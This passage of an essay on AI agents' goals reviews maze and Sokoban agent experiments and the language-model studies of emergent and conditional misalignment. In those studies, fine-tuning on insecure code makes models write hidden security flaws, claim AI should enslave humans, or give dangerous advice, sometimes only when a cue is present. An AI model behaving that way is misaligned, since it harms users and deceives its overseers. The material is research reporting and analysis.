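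A network that picked a goal at random in each maze would not be this predictable, but a noisy planner that valued two places could be, as the lamp example showed. The details of the three features therefore matter.

### What a planner would count

A planner that wanted only the cheese would go to it in every maze, apart from mistakes, and one that wanted only the corner would get the cheese only by accident. The mouse did neither, so the fairer comparison is with a planner that gives the cheese a fixed value C and the corner a fixed value T. Training discounts later rewards, so suppose that the planner multiplies each value by γ, a number slightly below 1, for every step it takes to get there. If the cheese is c steps from the fork and the corner is t steps away, the planner prefers the cheese when

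γᶜ · C > γᵗ · T

which is the same as

c − t < log(C/T) / log(1/γ)

The right-hand side is the same in every maze, so only the number of steps matters. As with the lamp behind the low wall, cheese that looks close but takes many steps to reach should count as far away.

Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still helped to predict the outcome when the regression already included walking distance. They concluded that seeing the cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it, as the entangled account predicts. This planner doesn't need straight-line distance, but a weaker one might use it as a rough guide to walking distance.

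Two members of the team, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, then checked how far to trust this result. Cheese that is close in a straight line is usually also close by the path through the maze, and the two distances had a correlation of 0.886. A regression can't reliably separate the effects of features that are this strongly correlated, so Peli and Alex removed one feature at a time.

| Features used | Accuracy |
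|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without walking distance from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance from fork to cheese | 81.7% |
| Without straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |

The two distances from the fork contributed about equally, and neither weight changed sign in 200 regressions on random subsets of the features. But in a second batch of 10,000 runs, removing the straight-line distance from fork to cheese did not reduce the regression's accuracy. In edited mazes, lengthening the walk to the cheese without moving the cheese reliably made the mouse less likely to set off toward it. Edits that changed the straight-line distance were harder to make and had mixed results. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner ended up only weakly believing in the straight-line effect, and Turner regretted making it a headline result.

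The effect of straight-line distance may be unusually strong in the network that Mini and colleagues studied in detail. It was one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues had trained, with cheese regions from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues ran the regression on the 13 that sometimes pursued cheese far from the corner, using about 550 mazes for each. The weight on straight-line distance from the fork was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one. The network they had studied in detail had the largest negative weight, but they didn't choose it for this effect, since it was the first one they had looked at.

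The distance from the cheese to the corner is much better evidence against the two-goal planner. Once c and t are fixed, this distance should not affect the planner's choice, yet removing it worsened the predictions by far the most, and its weight was negative in all 13 networks. The mouse made a four-square detour in one maze for cheese fairly near the corner, but in another it ignored cheese only two squares off its route, apparently because the cheese was too far from the corner. Shard theory can explain this simply, because the mouse had earned its rewards from cheese near the corner and so would be most strongly attracted to cheese there.

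In the team's first analysis, however, the mouse got the cheese more often when a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the fork to the corner region, was larger. The team had expected the reverse and later dismissed the effect as a statistical artifact, but the inequality above predicts it, because a larger t favors the cheese. The mouse may therefore have made something like a planner's trade-off, with an attraction to cheese that also depended on where the cheese was.

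Peli and Alex also suggested a fixed objective that might explain the strongest effects. The mouse would receive some value on every step, more the closer it was to the corner, plus a constant amount whenever it shared a square with the cheese. It would discount future value and not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. They doubted that this model would hold up against detailed predictions, but they hadn't tested it.

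### Channels that track the cheese

The network processes the maze image in layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids, called channels, whose numbers (activations) record what the layer has detected at each location. Halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was. So the network detects cheese far from the corner too, at least up to this point, and the mouse doesn't ignore that cheese simply because the network failed to detect it.

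To test whether these channels affect behavior, the team replaced their activations with those from a different maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, the swap changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. In a control where the walls differed but the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore influence the choice mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry some other information that affects it, since the control figure was above zero.

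The effect was much smaller when averaged over every square in 30 mazes. Action probabilities shifted by 1.26% when the cheese locations differed and 0.88% when they matched. For 11 other channels picked at random, the shifts were 0.54% and 0.60%. The team had expected a clearer difference.

They also tried to weaken the network's pursuit of cheese. They recorded its activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese present and once without, and subtracted the difference from the activations throughout the maze. In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse usually headed for the top right instead. Adding the difference had almost no effect. Subtracting a difference recorded in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. The edit therefore seems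 mostly to have hidden the cheese at one location, rather than providing a general control for how much the network seeks cheese.

A similar edit, based on a maze with a path that reached farther into the top-right corner, drew the mouse more strongly to that corner. When the team combined the two edits, both still worked, and the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Independent tendencies would produce this behavior, but so would a planner that valued both places and could no longer see the cheese.

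A separate analysis of the last convolutional layer found channels that push the mouse in particular directions. High activity in one of them makes the mouse go up. When the cheese was in the training region and this channel was highly active, the route to the cheese almost always led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, high activity still sent the mouse up about 95% of the time, but usually away from the cheese. Switching the channel off in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%. This resembles the sum of tendencies in the entangled account, with one tendency now reducing success. It does not prove that the network works this way, since a planner heading for the corner would also need some way to signal "up".

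### Redirecting the mouse with one number

Readers had disagreed about whether anyone could steer the mouse to chosen places by editing activations by hand. One put the probability that this was impossible at 75%, and another at 7%. Mini and colleagues partly succeeded by changing a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels that track the cheese. They set it to 5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

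To measure this, they took the direct route to each square and calculated

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ)^(1/k)

where k is the number of steps and each p is the probability that the mouse makes the correct move at that step. This is an average that allows comparison between long and short routes. With the cheese removed, it came to 0.647 in 13-by-13 mazes when they edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures sound higher than they are. A mouse with a 0.695 chance of the correct move at every step would complete a ten-step route without a single wrong move only 2.6% of the time, though it could still recover from a mistake and arrive later.

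The edits targeted squares near the route from the start to the top-right corner much more reliably than squares farther from it, although they raised the average at every distance. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team had not found.

The mouse could still get through a maze after one activation out of 32,768 was changed, and it reached a new place, which supports a separable objective. If every part of its skill had depended on its old destination, the change should have either had no effect or disrupted its navigation. At least some of the route-finding machinery evidently works with different targets.

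The mouse was still drawn to the top right, as the entangled account predicts. If the network were a planner with only one goal, replacing that goal should have worked about equally well for every square.

The edit may have left the mouse's goal unchanged. The 11 channels record where the cheese is, so a high value in a new place is like false information about its location. A planner whose only goal was cheese would also go to the new place. One forecaster had anticipated this problem, and their 12% forecast was for an edit that changed what the mouse was trying to do in a less trivial way than editing where it perceives the cheese. The retargeted mouse also sometimes failed to go to the false cheese, much as the unedited mouse sometimes failed to go to real cheese. A better test of whether the goal can be replaced would be an edit that made the mouse go to something other than cheese, such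 as dead ends, in every maze.

### Was the network too simple to plan?

In the discussion of Peli and Alex's results, one reader argued that the network was too weak to show what smarter agents will be like. A larger network with a different architecture might learn an explicit method for finding paths, and its behavior would then be easier to predict by assuming it pursues a goal. The reader expected this to happen at or below human-level ability.

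Turner replied that the network was strong enough for its task. A version with a quarter as many channels in each layer had also learned to get the cheese every time, and a team member who retrained the network saw similar behavior. Turner thought explicit search was "basically ruled out" unless the architecture changed a lot, because deep convolutional networks represent search awkwardly. Each layer passes information only a short distance across the image, and this network has just 15 such layers.

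This reply weakens the study as a test between the two accounts. If the architecture could not support a search, training could not have produced one, even if one would have been useful. The results would then be weak evidence about networks that can search.

Another reader blamed the simple training task rather than the network's size. The first reader agreed that the training mattered, and predicted that slightly more varied training would produce a mouse that almost always found the cheese. For example, the cheese could be placed at 25 fixed squares scattered around the maze instead of in one block. Turner thought this change had a good chance of bringing the network closer to seeking cheese everywhere, but doubted that most slight changes would. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 block sometimes went to the corner.

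The later results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues give each of them some support. Varied positions did correct their agents, but with ordinary training, the positions had to be varied in about a tenth of levels. Their mazes are also different, because blocks are placed at random and there can be more than one shortest route.

The first reader also offered a bet at even odds that a medium or very large DreamerV3, trained on the same mazes, would get the cheese in over 90% of test mazes, and gave about a 20% chance of over 99%. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning system with separate networks for predicting what will happen, estimating future reward, and choosing actions. The original network had reached the cheese in 69% of mazes in the team's first sample. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by more than 90% and very surprised by more than 99%. Nobody seems to have published a result.

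The bet would not have settled which account was right. A planner whose learned goal was the top-right corner would have a separable objective but would rarely get the cheese. A bundle of habits with a strong enough attraction to cheese could win the bet for the reader. DreamerV3 also does no tree search when it acts, because its action network responds directly to the model's current summary of the situation. A more informative test would check whether the cheese's distance from the corner still affected DreamerV3's choices when the walking distances stayed the same.

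### Planning found in Sokoban agents

Since the maze study appeared in 2023, researchers have found much stronger evidence of planning in other networks. Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed one Sokoban network, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines another with the same architecture. Neither network was built with a model of the game or a search procedure.

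Bush and colleagues trained simple decoders to read, from the network's activations, the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Together, these directions form a plan for the whole board. In one level, the plan initially took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way. After a few more rounds of internal computation, the network replaced this with a longer route that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans improved.

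The researchers then edited the plans. In levels built with a short and a long route, they added activations that marked the short route as unused and pointed toward the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. With random edits of similar size, it walked the long way in only 28% to 34% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 4% to 32%. The plans therefore help cause the agent's behavior.

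Planning is more useful in Sokoban than in the cheese maze, because one bad push can make a Sokoban level impossible to solve, whereas a mouse that takes a wrong turn can walk back. The Sokoban networks' architecture also helps them plan. They run their layers three times before each move and carry information from one move to the next, so they can extend a plan repeatedly. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a type of convolutional network without this recurrence. Turner's view that such networks could hardly learn to search therefore seems too strong, although this evidence doesn't show that the maze network learned to search.

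The network also planned in some situations unlike those in training. Bush and colleagues tested it on levels with extra boxes and targets, and even on levels without the agent, and it still formed sensible plans. When a new wall blocked a route partway through a level, the network planned another route. When a wall disappeared, it switched to the better route this opened. These were selected examples from hand-built levels, so they don't show how often the network succeeds.

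Taufeeque and colleagues had trained their network on 10-by-10 boards, and it failed on a 16-by-16 level with a long zigzag route. When they multiplied the weights that carry information from one round of computation to the next by 1.2, the network solved this level and similar ones of up to 25 by 25. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. For these tests they had to replace the network's final layers, which accept only boards of the original size.

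The failure on the zigzag level was a capability failure, because the network could not keep such a long plan stable. Nothing suggests that it had begun to pursue a different goal. Strengthening the weights restored its skill, and it still pushed boxes to targets, which is some evidence that its skill and its goal are separate. The separation is incomplete, though, because the network's preferences for short paths and for going straight are part of how it plans. For example, the weights that continue a path straight ahead are larger than those that turn it.

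These experiments also didn't test whether the goal could be replaced. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route, but the agent was still solving the level. Training had rewarded the agents for getting boxes onto targets wherever the targets were, so it didn't leave the goal ambiguous as the cheese maze did. A closer comparison would train a Sokoban network with the targets always in one corner, then test it with the targets elsewhere. A network with a separable objective should consistently plan toward either the targets or the corner. If entangled heuristics choose its destinations, the network might plan competently in every level but switch between the targets and the corner depending on how closely the board resembled its training levels.

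## Choices among unfamiliar objects across hundreds of agents

A study of one network can't show whether a second training run would produce the same preferences. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach various objects, then recorded which object each agent went to when a maze contained two.

The mazes were 8-by-8 grids with randomly placed walls. In each stage of training, the agent learned to reach one goal object, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on a single goal, and others trained on one goal and then a second. In some stages the maze also held a distractor, an object that was not the goal. The training goals combined three colors (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). For the tests, Brown and Young added green, the circle and the hollow diamond, which gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. They measured how often each agent reached each object first,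 and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

### One score for each object

They summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Every object gets one number V, and the agent should choose object A over object B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the scores also predict choice rates for pairs that weren't used to calculate them. If an agent chooses A over B in 70% of episodes, and B over C in 70%, it should choose A over C in 84%.

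Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of these held-out pairs, and the predicted rates were off by about 9 percentage points on average.

Training did not require this consistency. An agent that trained only on red crosses never had to choose between a blue ring and a green circle, so any way of choosing between them would have earned the same reward. It could have gone to whichever object was farther left, or preferred the ring to the circle, the circle to a plus and the plus to the ring. If the outcomes for different pairs had been unrelated, the held-out predictions would have been right about half the time.

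This counts against one kind of context-dependence, in which an object's attraction depends on what else is on offer. But entangled heuristics needn't be context-dependent in that way. If each object triggers a tendency to approach it with a fixed strength, the softmax gives the same formula as Elo, apart from the scale. A planner with a fixed value for each object and an agent with habits of fixed strength would therefore both have consistent scores.

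The measure also leaves out most of the cues that could tell those two apart. The positions of walls and objects varied between mazes, and the rate for each pair is an average over all the mazes. An agent that went to the ring when it was close and to the circle otherwise would have a rate somewhere in the middle, and the two objects would get similar Elo scores, as if the agent valued them about equally. The figure of 89.73% also excludes pairs whose rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, so it would probably exclude this agent's choices between the ring and the circle.

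### Which features the agents valued

Averaged over agents, shape influenced choices more than color. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Of all the features, the cross had the strongest influence and black, which is also the color of the maze walls, had the weakest.

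Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. To check that this was general, Brown and Young compared training sequences that differed only in one feature of the first goal, and they found the same pattern.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature and suppressed the new one. An agent that trained on another red object before the red cross had a stronger preference for red, and a much weaker one for crosses, than an agent that trained on the red cross alone. An agent's score often drops when its goal changes, but with some goals that shared a feature, the score did not drop. These training records suggest that the agent already went to the new object because it was red, so training had little left to correct.

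### Predicting choices from training history

Brown and Young turned these patterns into a model called latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's choices from a description of its training, without using the network's 4.8 million parameters. In its simplest form, the model keeps ten numbers, one for each color and one for each shape. An object's total value is its color value plus its shape value. The model simulates training by changing these values in small steps. When the goal is a red cross, it changes the values of red and cross in whatever direction makes reaching the goal more likely. A bonus for randomness stops the goal's total value from rising once it reaches a target T.

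For now, we ignore effects between features and assume that all features learn equally fast. If the goal's current value is v, training adds (T − v)/2 to both the value of its color and the value of its shape.

If T = 4 and every feature starts at zero, training on a red cross has to add 4 points, so red and cross get 2 each. If the next goal is a red plus, it already has a value of 2 because it is red. Training adds the missing 2 points, so red rises to 3 and plus to 1, while cross stays at 2. The agent now values the red cross at 5 and the red plus at 4, so it prefers its old goal to its most recent one. With both in the maze, it would go to the red cross about 73% of the time.

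| Training | Red | Cross | Plus | Value of a red cross | Value of a red plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red plus only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red plus, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Cross keeps its value because the second stage contains no crosses. Plus stops at 1 instead of the 2 it would have reached alone. Reversing the order reverses the preference, and Brown and Young did find that order mattered when the goals shared a feature. If the goals share no features, as with a blue cross followed by a red plus, all four features end at 2 in either order.

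Psychologists call the suppression of the new feature "blocking". Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. The model's update closely resembles that of the Rescorla–Wagner model, a 1972 theory of animal conditioning.

In the full model, features can be learned at different speeds, and training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another. In the version Brown and Young fitted to their agents, cross is learned about twice as fast as red, and diamond somewhat more slowly than red. If we still ignore effects between features, training on a red cross would divide the 4 points into about 2.7 for cross and 1.3 for red, while training on a red diamond would give 1.7 to diamond and 2.3 to red. This fits the contrast between the agents trained on those two objects. Shape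 has an advantage over color only on average, since red and blue are both learned faster than diamond.

The table compares several ways of predicting the agents' choices. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed rates, so lower is better.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for each object and for neither | 0.368 |
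| Last training stage only | 0.204 |
| All training stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Feature values fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |
| Object scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, and ignoring the order makes them only slightly worse. The bottom two rows use the choices they are meant to explain, so they are not forecasts, but they show how close to additive the preferences were. Giving every object a separate score improves on equal chances, and adding a color value to a shape value achieves 88% of that improvement.

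The model also predicted the choices of agents trained in ways it had not been fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for a forecast of equal chances. However, excluding episodes that ended at neither object, the model identified the preferred object in 79% of pairs, compared with about 90% for Elo scores fitted to the agent's other choices.

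### When color wins

An earlier experiment had the opposite result for color and shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of episodes (n = 102), excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to get there.

Brown and Young connect their result to convolutional networks' tendency to classify images by shape. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a network trained on photographs had to match a new object to one with either the same shape or the same color. It chose the shape match 68% of the time on one set of images and 97% on another.

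However, the architecture can't be the whole explanation. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) found that three different kinds of network relied mainly on color when color, shape, size and orientation all predicted the correct label equally well. This preference hardly varied over ten random starting points. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* that convolutional networks have no intrinsic preference for shape. The networks they built were about equally accurate on ordinary images but performed very differently on images with reversed brightness, which changes the colors but not the shapes.

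The size of the objects may account for part of the disagreement. Brown and Young drew each object on a square of 16 by 16 pixels. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that, in the yellow-line experiment, shrinking the image for the network left the visible objects only one to four pixels in size. Few shapes are recognizable at that size. The shrinking also erased the line in about half of the mazes and the gem in about a fifth. The 89% is fairly weak evidence for a preference, because the agent often couldn't see the alternative.

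### The same training with a different seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the task with clearly visible objects in 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends. They trained over 1,000 agents in batches. Agents within a batch differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and the mazes it trains on. After training on a yellow line, most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line in the test was green, however, many agents went to the line and others went to the gem, so the seed alone could reverse the preference.

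The likely cause is the way the network receives color. Each image arrives as three grids, for red, green and blue light, and yellow shows up in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. On a black background, an agent that relies on the red grid can't detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both objects, and the green line looks the same as the line from training. An apparent preference for shape can therefore come from an arbitrary choice of grid.

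If the choice of grid causes these preferences, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should tend to prefer the yellow gem to a red line. They did, but the relationship explained only 56% of the variation between agents, so the choice of grid can't be the only cause. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about both shape and color. Agents that trained on a red line, which is visible in only one grid, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

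These differences don't favor either account of what is inside the network. A planner and a bundle of habits both need to detect the goal object, and either could have ended up with a detector that uses the red grid.

Variation between seeds makes averages hard to interpret. On black backgrounds, the agents trained on a yellow line split roughly evenly between those that preferred a red line and those that preferred a green one, with many showing no strong preference. An agent in these mazes steps on the other object by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing one object in 80% of episodes is about as strong as a preference can look. If 50 agents chose red at that rate and 50 chose green, the group would average 50% red, just as if all 100 agents were indifferent. A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that the agents' goals changed from episode to episode, even though each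 agent had a consistent preference.

Averaging agents' choices can produce circular preferences. Suppose one agent ranks red above green above blue, another ranks green above blue above red, and a third ranks blue above red above green. Two of the three prefer red to green, two prefer green to blue, and two prefer blue to red. No single ranking fits these majority preferences, even though each agent's own preferences are consistent. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a related problem with average test scores, where the mean falls between the training runs that succeed and those that fail.

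Brown and Young avoided this by fitting Elo scores to each agent separately. But they trained each agent with a single seed, so chance may explain some of the differences between agents. Their findings about shape and persistence average over many combinations of goals, which should cancel much of that variation. Chance may also account for part of the model's remaining error, because a description of the training goals can't predict the effect of a seed.

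Rare cases are harder to detect by testing a single trained system. Of 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

### How the rankings bear on the two accounts

A planner with a fixed function U should rank objects consistently, and most of these agents did. U can also contain leftover values. For example, a planner whose U gives 3 points for red, 2 for a cross and 1 for a plus would earn full reward in both stages of the worked example, and it could use the same U in every maze. Additive values are therefore compatible with a separable objective.

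These results are less compatible with the idea of a goal slot that further training overwrites. If the second goal had replaced the first, the last training stage alone should have predicted the agents' choices about as well as the whole history. The separable account does little to explain why U would contain a residue of earlier goals. Entangled heuristics make that residue unsurprising, because a tendency that reward has strengthened persists until something weakens it. Latent policy gradients also forecasts behavior from training history, as shard theorists had proposed, and its numerical predictions could easily have been wrong.

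The study supports the entangled account of how preferences form and the separable account's prediction that they will be stable from one choice to the next. It doesn't test whether the preferences are separate from the skills used to satisfy them.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes an agent trained in mazes with locks that forced it to collect a blue key, then a green one, then a red one, before it could reach a gem. In a test maze without locks, where it could go straight to any of the four objects, it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding the same number to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and it could still find its way around. The same kind of edit in that layer sent it to the red key at most 52% of the time.

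The agent can evidently navigate without heading for the blue key. But activations in this layer normally rise as the agent collects keys. As in the cheese maze, the edit may have worked like false information, in this case that the agent already had the blue key, and so caused it to move on to the next step of its usual sequence.

Brown and Young studied one architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two training stages. Different features may well be prominent in other networks, as the conflicting results on color and shape suggest. Persistence may be more general, and *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) also treats image networks' reliance on misleading cues as partly a product of their learning history. But a model that adds up features is unusually well suited to objects that divide neatly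 into a color and a shape, and most goals don't divide so neatly.

An experimenter could still test the same agents more directly, with tests like those for the lamp robot. The experimenter could repeatedly offer each agent the same pair of objects while changing only the wall color, or lengthening the walk to one object without moving it. If an agent's ranking changed with the wall color, a single score for each object would no longer describe what it pursued.

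## Language models: a new goal everywhere, or only in some contexts

The maze agents began training with random parameters, but a language model already has many skills and ways of behaving before it is fine-tuned, or trained further on a small set of examples. It has learned to continue text by all sorts of writers, and its developers have usually then trained it to answer as a helpful assistant. If the fine-tuning examples show one narrow kind of bad conduct, researchers can check whether the model also misbehaves in other situations. The bad conduct should appear everywhere if fine-tuning changed a goal that all the model's behavior serves, but mainly in situations that resemble the examples if it strengthened a tendency with a trigger.

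Most of these experiments train the model to imitate example answers, without any reward. They therefore test the general idea of entangled heuristics more than they test shard theory, which is about what reward strengthens.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or advising a bored user to do something dangerous. The team calls this spread of bad behavior emergent misalignment.

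To measure misalignment, they repeatedly asked the models eight open-ended questions and had another model score the answers for harm, excluding incoherent ones. Although every training example was bad, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o never did. The figure was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, while weaker models were hardly affected. The fine-tuned models also typically still refused explicit requests for harmful help.

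A habit of writing insecure code would not explain bad advice about boredom, so the training changed something broader. But a single new goal doesn't explain the results well either. The model answered the same question sometimes harmfully and sometimes harmlessly. A noisy planner varies like this when two options have nearly equal scores, and it is hard to think of a simple goal that scores ordinary advice and criminal advice about equally. A planner with the goal of harming people would also have little reason to announce that humans should be enslaved. Betley and colleagues describe the conduct as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization.

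The format of the question also affected how often the models gave misaligned answers. In another experiment, the team instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, which produced many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences. The resulting models gave misaligned answers most often when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. Similarly, the models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as strings in the programming language Python, including some models that had seemed unaffected when asked the ordinary questions.

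### Bad conduct that waits for a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a proposed remedy for emergent misalignment, which is to mix the bad training examples with ordinary ones. Betley and colleagues cite an earlier finding that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before emergent misalignment appeared. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and found that even models trained on 90% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, the misaligned answers returned, and some appeared even in models trained on only 5% insecure code.

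In a second experiment, the training examples were all recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and no other recipe did. The fine-tuned models gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers rewrote the same questions to be set at sea, some answers became misaligned, although the new questions didn't ask for recipes. The table shows these results and others from the same study.

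| Model and fine-tuning examples | Cue added to the test | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | Boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
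| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The cue doesn't change what the user wants to know or what the answer would lead to, so a planner with one fixed goal should give much the same advice with or without it. Someone could propose that the goal is to harm only users who mention the sea or want Python strings, but that explanation needs another exception for every new result.

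The softmax rule for entangled heuristics describes the pattern easily. If the Python cue added about 4.4 points to the score of a misaligned answer, the rate would rise from 0.4% to 25%. For GPT-4.1, a rise from 2.1% to 43.3% corresponds to about 3.6 points. These figures are rough because they are averages over eight questions, some of which gave odd results. For example, when the model was offered one wish, a larger share of insecure code in training sometimes led to fewer misaligned answers under the coding cue. This would not happen if more bad examples simply strengthened a tendency toward misaligned answers. The researchers trained six models at each of three mixtures to check that the result was not chance.

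The last row of the table is more encouraging. Extended training on ordinary conversations after the insecure code removed nearly all of the bad behavior, including most of what the cue could bring back. The rest appeared in answers to two of the eight questions. However, a developer who ran only the standard questions would have found nothing wrong with the model.

### Why the broad change comes more easily

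Training on insecure code can change a model's advice about boredom, which is strange because a change affecting only code would be enough. Soligo and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a network can learn the narrow change, but only with an additional training penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the error measure that Brown and Young used. Without the penalty, the network learns general misalignment. The general version fits the training examples better, holds up better when the network is disturbed, and has more influence on how the model handles text like its pretraining data.

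This suggests why the two sets of results differ. When every example is insecure code, nothing in the training discourages a change to the model's behavior in general, and that change is the easiest to learn. Ordinary conversations in the mixture do discourage it, because a generally malicious model will imitate them badly. A model that is malicious only around code can imitate both kinds of example. If this is right, whether bad conduct spreads or appears only with a cue depends less on whether language models have separable goals than on which situations the training covered.

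Betley and colleagues also tracked misalignment during training, hoping that it would begin only after the model had learned the coding task, so that stopping early could avoid it. They fine-tuned several copies of an open model on either secure or insecure code and tested them every ten steps. After about 40 steps, the copies trained on insecure code became steadily more likely to give misaligned answers, while the others did not. Both groups were still improving at their coding tasks, so no stopping point gave the full skill without the misalignment. This resembles the entangled account's claim that skill and motive develop together. But the extra penalty did separate them, so their connection results from how training usually goes, and the network can learn the skill without the motive.

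### A character in place of a goal

Another explanation is that the model adopts a character. Its initial training text contains helpful experts, careless programmers, villains and many others. To predict what each would write next, the model has to learn what such people are like. On this view, developers later train it to write as one character, the assistant. Training on code with hidden security flaws then shifts the assistant toward the kind of character who would secretly sabotage a user's code. In fiction and elsewhere, such characters also give cruel advice and admire tyrants.

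Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a malicious programmer would put a flaw into half of all tasks, and a helpful one would do so by accident in one task out of a hundred. A flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious rather than helpful by 50. But if the user has asked for flawed code to show to a class, both programmers would provide it, so a flawed answer doesn't change the odds. Training doesn't literally calculate such odds, but it may have a similar effect. When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example for teaching, the broad misalignment didn't appear. They concluded that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters, as well as their content.

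A character can be coherent without having a separable goal. A villain's traits go together because they occur together in text, and they need not all serve one goal. A planner that wanted to hurt people would stop boasting about it once boasting got in the way, but a model playing a villain might well continue. The character explanation therefore accounts for why the bad conduct is both broad and unstrategic.

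Some evidence for the separable account comes from inside the networks. Betley and colleagues describe other researchers' work identifying patterns of activity that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, later became active on requests unrelated to code. Other teams found directions in a network's activity that make the model more or less misaligned when researchers add or subtract them. These edits resemble retargeting, since one small change affects behavior on many topics. They are evidence that how a model behaves is partly separate from its knowledge and skills. But they support only half of the separable account, because a way of behaving is not an outcome that the model plans toward.

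The misalignment also does not depend on the assistant character that developers add. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. It answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a programming task. After training on insecure code, the model still gave misaligned answers at a high rate. The researchers advise caution about the exact figures, because it is hard to distinguish a misaligned answer from insecure code when the answer is part of a program.

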